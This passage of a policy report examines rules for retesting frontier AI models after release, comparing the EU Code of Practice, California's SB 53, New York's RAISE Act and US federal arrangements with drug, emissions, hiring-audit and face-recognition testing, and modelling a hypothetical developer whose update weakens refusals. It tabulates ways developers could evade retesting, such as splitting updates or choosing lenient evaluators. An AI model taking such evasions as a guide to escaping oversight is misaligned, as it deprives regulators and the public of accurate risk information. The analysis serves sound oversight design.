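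The European Union had relied more on government tests before sale and had no programme for testing cars already in use. In September 2017 it began requiring a road test for new car models, using portable equipment to measure exhaust. Road results vary with weather, hills and driving style, so the EU at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides and later reduced the allowance. Realistic tests need a margin because their results vary more than those of standard tests, but even with a generous margin, a road test would have caught a car emitting 15 times the limit.

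The West Virginia researchers needed no permission from Volkswagen. Anyone can get a diesel car and drive it with measuring equipment in the back, and the manufacturer can't replace the engine overnight. When outsiders test an AI service through its maker's servers, the maker can refuse them access or change the model between tests.

### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York

New York City bars employers from using automated tools that score or rank job candidates, and that substantially assist or replace a human decision, unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit. The city's commissioner for consumer and worker protection described these rules to the council in *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce* (Mayuga, 2025). Enforcement began in July 2023.

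The auditor reports a simple "impact ratio" by sex and by race or ethnicity. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's ratio is $30/40$, or 0.75. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool. The employer also chooses and pays the auditor, who must be independent of the tool's maker.

Very few companies published audits. Fleischer-Black found published results from five companies soon after the law took effect (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to candidates from 13.

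The other employers may have complied with the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool substantially assists a decision, and one that decides it does not has nothing to publish. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing uses no such tool, has decided the law does not cover its tool, or is ignoring the law. Employers have a reason to exploit this ambiguity, since a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination.

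The city did little to resolve the ambiguity. In December 2025, the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a page by a company that sells compliance help, reports that city staff reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 in the same group. It also reports that the city had received only two complaints in two years, and that staff correctly routed three of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city's helpline.

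Relying on complaints to find violations was a poor design, because rejected candidates rarely know that software produced the rejection. The fines start at up to $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations. They might add up for a tool in daily use, but only if someone checks for compliance.

### NIST's face-recognition tests

For years, developers of face-recognition software have voluntarily submitted their programs to an ongoing independent test at NIST. NIST runs each program on its own computers, using photographs that the developer does not have. The program may not connect to any server. If NIST detects an attempt to connect, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes the reports.

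*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes NIST rules that address several problems found on AI leaderboards. In most parts of the test, a developer may submit only one program every four months, partly to limit how fast it can tune to the hidden photographs. At that rate, trying 27 variants, as Meta did on Arena within a few months, would take more than eight years. NIST publishes results quickly, republishes the whole comparison whenever a new program finishes, and archives the old reports, so a developer cannot collect several private scores and release only the best. The exception is that NIST does not normally post results for a program that runs too slowly.

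NIST can also use the programme to study questions that developers might not have chosen. NIST reports that in 2019 it used more than 18 million photographs to measure differences between demographic groups for nearly 200 programs from nearly 100 developers. It could run this test itself because it already had the software, whereas New York's law relied on each employer to commission a bias test.

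Companies take part in NIST's facial recognition tests because customers expect it, not because they would be fined for staying out. According to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*, a NIST evaluation is a basic condition of many public and private contracts, sometimes an explicit one. New participants were still joining the programme in March 2026.

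NIST's results have limits too. The agency normally runs only a developer's two newest programs on new photographs, so an older program that customers still use may keep its old score. It tests what the developer submits, which may differ from the product installed at an airport. Face recognition is also much easier to test than a general-purpose AI model, because there is a definite answer to whether two photographs show the same person. A company can also hand over a compact program more readily than the weights of its most valuable model.

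### What separated the rules that worked

The four mandatory or standing schemes differ in ways that help to explain their results.

| Scheme | Who chooses the tester | Deadline and penalty | Poor results | Conditions of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA confirmatory trials | The company | An agreed date; the FDA can withdraw approval | The FDA sees them and can act | Real patients, though often an indirect measure |
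| US car tests before 2015 | The maker, plus a small EPA programme | Mandatory after sale; recalls and heavy penalties | The EPA can order a recall | No |
| New York's hiring audits | The employer | Yearly; small fines, rarely enforced | The employer publishes them if it decides the law applies | Often, with data on past candidates |
| NIST's face tests | NIST runs them itself | None; customers expect a result | NIST publishes nearly all of them | Realistic photographs, but not the installed product |

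Having an independent tester helped less than one might expect. The EPA was independent but missed Volkswagen's cheating because it used a test the cars could recognise. Drug companies run their own confirmatory trials, and the results regularly prevent their drugs from being approved. The companies have to state the main outcome in advance and show the data to a regulator, so they have less freedom to choose whichever outcome looks best. In New York, the auditor's independence hardly mattered because the employer could decide no audit was necessary.

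Penalties worked when the authority controlled something the company still wanted. The FDA has the most influence before it approves a drug, and customers can refuse to buy software that NIST has not tested. A deadline that falls after the company has what it wanted needs a credible threat behind it. More than half of the confirmatory trials missed their deadlines while the drugs stayed on sale.

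None of these cases is a controlled experiment, and drugs differ from AI models in a way that matters a lot for deadlines. A drug keeps the same formula for decades, so a confirmatory result that arrives after five years still describes what patients take. An AI developer may have replaced its model several times by then. But evaluators can repeat many AI tests in days or weeks, so a much shorter deadline would be realistic, provided it also applies when the developer changes the model.

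## Rules and proposals for periodic independent re-evaluation

The European Union and California have rules on when developers of the most capable models must assess them again. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply. In California, the duties are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) amended New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to impose nearly the same duties. The US federal government has only a voluntary arrangement. A company can meet several of these duties by reviewing or sending a document, even though they sound like requirements to retest.

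| Rule | When it applies | Who tests | What the public sees | Does anyone have to test the model again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, changed model | Before the release of a change that undermines the earlier risk finding | The developer, and usually outside evaluators | A summary, if risk management requires one | Yes, except where old results still apply |
| EU Code, a developer's most capable models | Every six months, with three exceptions | The same | The same | Yes, except where old results still apply |
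| EU Code, safety framework | At least every 12 months | Nobody | A summary, if risk management requires one | No, this is a document review |
| SB 53 and RAISE, changed model | At the release of a "substantially modified" version | Whoever the developer chooses | Summaries of the large developers' risk assessments | Only if the developer's own framework calls for it |
| SB 53 and RAISE, safety framework | Every year | Nobody | The new framework, if it changes materially | No, this is a document review |
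| SB 53 and RAISE, internal use of models | Every three months, or on another schedule | The developer | Nothing | No, the developer sends the state a summary of any assessments |
| US federal framework | Before first release | The government | Nothing so far | No known duty |

### The European Code

The Code covers risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. Developers who sign it run light tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose and justify themselves. They carry out a full assessment before release, and another whenever they have reasonable grounds to believe their case for calling the risk acceptable no longer holds. More training, new tools or more computing power per answer can all provide such grounds. A better testing method can too, so a developer may have to reassess a model that has not changed.

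When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers a new assessment, it has to finish that assessment before releasing the change. It doesn't have to repeat the parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", but it does have to reconsider every earlier result to decide whether it still applies.

A developer must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the developer has identified.

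A model qualifies for this last exception if it scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and if there are no "known differences" that would foreseeably raise the risk. It is then also exempt from outside evaluation and the public summary. A developer that has not measured whether an update weakened its model's refusals has no known difference to report, so it may be able to claim the exception more easily than a developer that checked. The Code partly guards against this by requiring a wide safety margin for uncertainty and by ruling out the exception if there are other reasonable grounds for concern.

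The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025, so it may never have gone through the full assessment. This matters less every month because few new frontier models score as low as those from early 2025.

Outside evaluators must be financially independent of the developer and free from its control. A developer can go without them if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. After release, it must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to that version's reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These terms are better than those in contracts that require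 OpenAI to approve publication. But the Code's monitoring duties end when the developer retires a model, so evaluators have no right to go back to an old version.

The Commission's AI Office receives a nearly unredacted report with all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for safety would fail. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders often won't be able to tell which tests a developer repeated.

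METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code into a schedule for an imaginary developer, with light tests each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of later training and before the model gets new tools. METR does not present this as its own recommendation. The draft also quotes Commission guidelines under which any later development from the same large training run counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so renaming an update doesn't end the developer's continuing duties.

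*EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) explains that the AI Act's rules for new general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026, and that the rules for models already on the market follow a year later. Since then, according to The Next Web, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, and it can appoint independent experts to do this. This could become the strongest check because the Commission does not need a developer's invitation, although it has no duty to test any model on any date.

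### California, New York and Washington

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must summarize in the report their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though they may report that none did. Smaller developers report basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

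Each large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The law requires developers to follow their frameworks, but a company that defines "substantial" narrowly could retune a model every month without publishing anything new.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This discourages companies from hiding a rerun's results more than it discourages them from skipping the rerun. A company that reran a danger test, got a worse result and kept repeating the old one would struggle to claim good faith, while a company that never reran the test would find it much easier.

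An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The auditors would have checked whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, which is different from testing the models. The enacted law does not require these audits.

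New York's legislators also dropped an audit requirement, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts. The amended act copies most of California's wording but gives the state more control. California lets a large developer set its own "reasonable schedule" for sending summaries about internal use, while in New York a new office in the financial regulator must agree to the schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the regulator's rulemaking powers as broad, so New York may yet require more detailed reports.

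The federal arrangement began with Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that security agencies are building a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The government asks developers of models above a secret threshold to give it access for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. It cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

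The administration finalised the details of the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it had not published them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework provides for a second test when a model changes. On 29 September the White House announced a further order and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the announcement, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

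The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, with no outside check for errors. The federation suggests having federally funded research centres do the assessments, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from developers.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed proposal for regular outside checks. They want independent organisations to verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, as accountants do with company finances. They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because many important details are rightly secret and take an expert to interpret. They also doubt that governments alone would have enough technical staff or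 move fast enough.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support:

- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system. The auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. This matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information and covers risks across the whole company. The paper proposes it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
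- AAL-3 leaves auditors with fewer assumptions to take on trust. It is not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.
- AAL-4 is continuous verification, strong enough to rule out material deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

Requiring developers to state the level could prevent a common misunderstanding among customers about what an advertised "independent audit" involves. The term might mean a week of testing through the developer's public service or six months of access to its records.

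To deal with findings that go out of date, the paper proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as company governance at regular intervals, with extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents. Automated monitoring would track faster changes in model behavior.

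Auditors could also choose their own measures instead of checking only those the company selected. Otherwise, they could confirm that a company ran a test as described even if the test was poor.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which would gain from more demand for audits. The paper's case for private auditors therefore needs careful scrutiny. Their financial interest doesn't weaken the argument that audit findings should expire, because that argument would apply equally to audits by a government laboratory.

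### What each design costs and how a developer could evade it

A retesting rule combines several choices, and a determined developer can find a way around any one of them.

| Design | Main cost | A way to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed dates | Money spent on models that have not changed | Release a risky update the day after the test |
| Tests after a change | Frequent tests, and disputes about what counts as a change | Split one large update into several small ones |
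| Expiry dates on claims | Accurate claims lapse when nobody pays to renew them | Renew the claim after a review of documents |
| Tests registered in advance, with every run logged | Paperwork, and less freedom to follow up surprises | Do the trial runs on computers outside the log |
| Evaluators chosen at random | Some evaluators will lack the right expertise | Get lenient firms admitted to the pool |
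| Evaluators paid from a common fund | A levy on the whole industry, and someone to manage it | Lobby for a budget too small for serious tests |
| Publication of failures | Clues for attackers, and a reason to run easier tests | Cancel a test before it counts as finished |
| Access to retired versions | Storage, security and hardware to run old models | Supply the old model without its original harness |

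Expiry dates most directly address a developer's reasons for not retesting. In the earlier approval example, the developer declined a further test because it had a 34% chance of losing its approval by testing and nothing to gain. If the approval expired anyway, the developer would be certain to lose it without the test and would have a 66% chance of keeping it with the test, so it would want to be tested. The same reasoning applies to a sales claim if somebody makes the company take down the old number.

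A rule that requires re-evaluation when a model changes should measure the change from the last fully tested version, as Anthropic's earlier policy did. It should not rely on effective compute alone, because that measure does not account for new tools.

A developer could register a test in advance, as drug researchers do, by publishing a digital fingerprint of its test plan. The fingerprint proves when the developer wrote the plan without revealing hidden questions. The log is harder to enforce and is most reliable when an evaluator or cloud provider keeps it.

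Choosing a lenient evaluator is another case of keeping the best of several tries. Suppose ten qualified evaluators use different methods, so the refusal rates they would report for the same model vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. A developer that knows which one is most lenient and picks it gains about 4.6 points on average ($1.54 \times 3$). Choosing at random reduces the average gain to zero, although any single evaluator may still be 3 points too generous or too harsh.

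In New York, large developers will share the cost of the state office that oversees them, which is a modest precedent for a common fund. A similar levy on developers could pay for evaluators, so that an evaluator would not lose a client by reporting unfavorable results.

### One model and three updates

Suppose a company called Alder releases a model on 1 January after a full assessment and updates it three times that year. The quick score measures hacking ability, so a higher score means a more dangerous model. The refusal rate is the share of dangerous requests that the model turns down.

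| Version | What changed | Effective compute, compared with the previous version | Quick score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | First release | | 40% | 98% |
| 1 March | Training for a warmer tone | 1.05 times | 40% | 90% |
| 1 June | A web browser and more time per task | Unchanged | 44% | 90% |
| 1 October | Further training | 1.6 times | 48% | 90% |

The next table shows when a full assessment would cover each update under each of six possible triggers. The last column counts the months of that year in which customers used a version that had not been fully assessed.

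| Trigger | March update | June update | October update | Months without a full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1 January | 10 months late | 7 months late | 3 months late | 10 |
| Every 1 January and 1 July | 4 months late | 1 month late | 3 months late | 7 |
| Effective compute doubles since the last full assessment | Missed | Missed | Missed | 10 |
| Quick score rises 5 points above the previous version | Missed | Missed | Missed | 10 |
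| Quick score rises 5 points above the last fully assessed version | 7 months late | 4 months late | Before release | 7 |
| Any change to training, tools or time per task | Before release | Before release | Before release | 0 |

The compute trigger misses all three updates, because together they multiply effective compute by only 1.68. The two score triggers use the same test and the same 5-point limit, but only the one that measures from a fixed starting point goes off. Neither score trigger responds to the March update, which weakened the safeguards most but did not make the model more capable.

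Requiring a full assessment at every change leaves no gaps but causes the longest delays. If each assessment takes the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests, Alder's updates would wait a total of 12 weeks. A less demanding rule would require quick tests of both hacking and refusals at every change, and a full assessment only when either result had moved by 5 points since the last full assessment. Alder would then do full assessments in March and October, and release the June update after the quick tests alone.

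The quick refusal test needs enough requests to detect a fall from 98% to 90%. With 500 requests per version, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so Alder would almost certainly notice the fall. With 50 requests per version, it would be 4.7 points, and Alder could mistake the fall for noise.

Fixed dates would still be useful alongside this rule. Even without an update, Alder's model could become less safe if attackers found a new jailbreak, or perform better if testers developed a better harness, and change-based triggers would not detect either.

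Under the EU Code, Alder would have to reassess the June and October versions before release if it considered the changes material. That seems likely, since the Code's own examples include new tools, more computing per answer and further training. The March version also involved further training, but Alder could argue that a change of tone was not material, especially if it hadn't tested refusals. Under SB 53, the requirement would depend on how Alder's framework defined a substantial modification. If the definition was a doubling of effective compute, Alder would not have to issue a new report all year.

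The other designs would help with different parts of the problem. An expiry rule tied to the version would remove the 98% figure from Alder's sales page on 1 March, though it would not reveal the true rate. A log would show whether Alder had tested refusals in March without publishing the result. An evaluator who found a 90% rate in July and had access to the January version could run both versions through the same test to establish whether the model or the judge had changed.

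### Objections

The most common complaint is that mandatory retests are slow and create paperwork without improving safety. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that six-monthly reports on whether developers follow their safety frameworks would divert safety staff into "redundant documentation". The published Code sets that interval at 12 months. The complaint is a good objection to document reviews, which take up specialists' time without showing how the model behaves now, but a weaker one to tests, especially automated ones. The Code also already exempts unchanged models from the six-monthly report.

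Delaying an update can also do harm when the update fixes a safety problem. A rule should let developers ship an urgent fix at once and test it afterwards. Developers would be tempted to call every update urgent, so the exemption would need a short deadline by which they must show the test results or withdraw the fix.

Small developers would find a 20-day assessment much harder to afford than OpenAI would. The laws mostly address this by requiring less of smaller companies. SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and the EU Code allows small companies to submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for support. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up with rich investors and no customers could train a very capable model. An exemption based on what the model can do, such as a version of the EU's "similarly safe" rule with stronger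 safeguards, would work better.

A shortage of evaluators is a more serious obstacle. Suppose ten developers each release three updates a year that need full assessments in the Code's four main risk areas, and each area takes a specialist team four weeks. That is 480 team-weeks of work a year, or ten teams working 48 weeks each. If quick tests screened out a third of the updates, about seven teams would be enough. Staffing those teams looks possible but hard, because the skills are scarce and developers can pay more for them. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme to help the field grow without lowering its standards. California's dropped proposal would have waited for the field to grow first, but few people will train as evaluators while nobody has to hire them.

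Keeping old versions available adds to the security risks of outside testing, because someone has to protect those versions for years. The EU Code requires evaluators to have suitable information security, and the Federation of American Scientists' research centres could handle the most sensitive work. The Federation concedes that putting an assessor between developers and the agencies that make the decisions adds time and expense.

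Auditors may also become too close to the companies that pay them. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, provides unusually good evidence of this from outside AI. Under the old system, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

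The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment, the pool or the repeat measurements had the largest effect. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Auditors of AI models can honestly disagree about more, so they have more room to be lenient without lying. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for auditors, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want an official body that checks the auditors' work and can revoke their accreditation.

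Routine audits can give false comfort, as Volkswagen's laboratory tests did. A certificate with a recent date might make customers less careful than no certificate. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and warn against a "checkbox exercise". The EU Code helps by requiring some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. A retesting rule could go further and reserve part of every assessment for new tasks that the evaluator chooses and the developer does not see in advance. Scores on those tasks would be harder to compare from year to year, so evaluators would also need to keep some old tasks.
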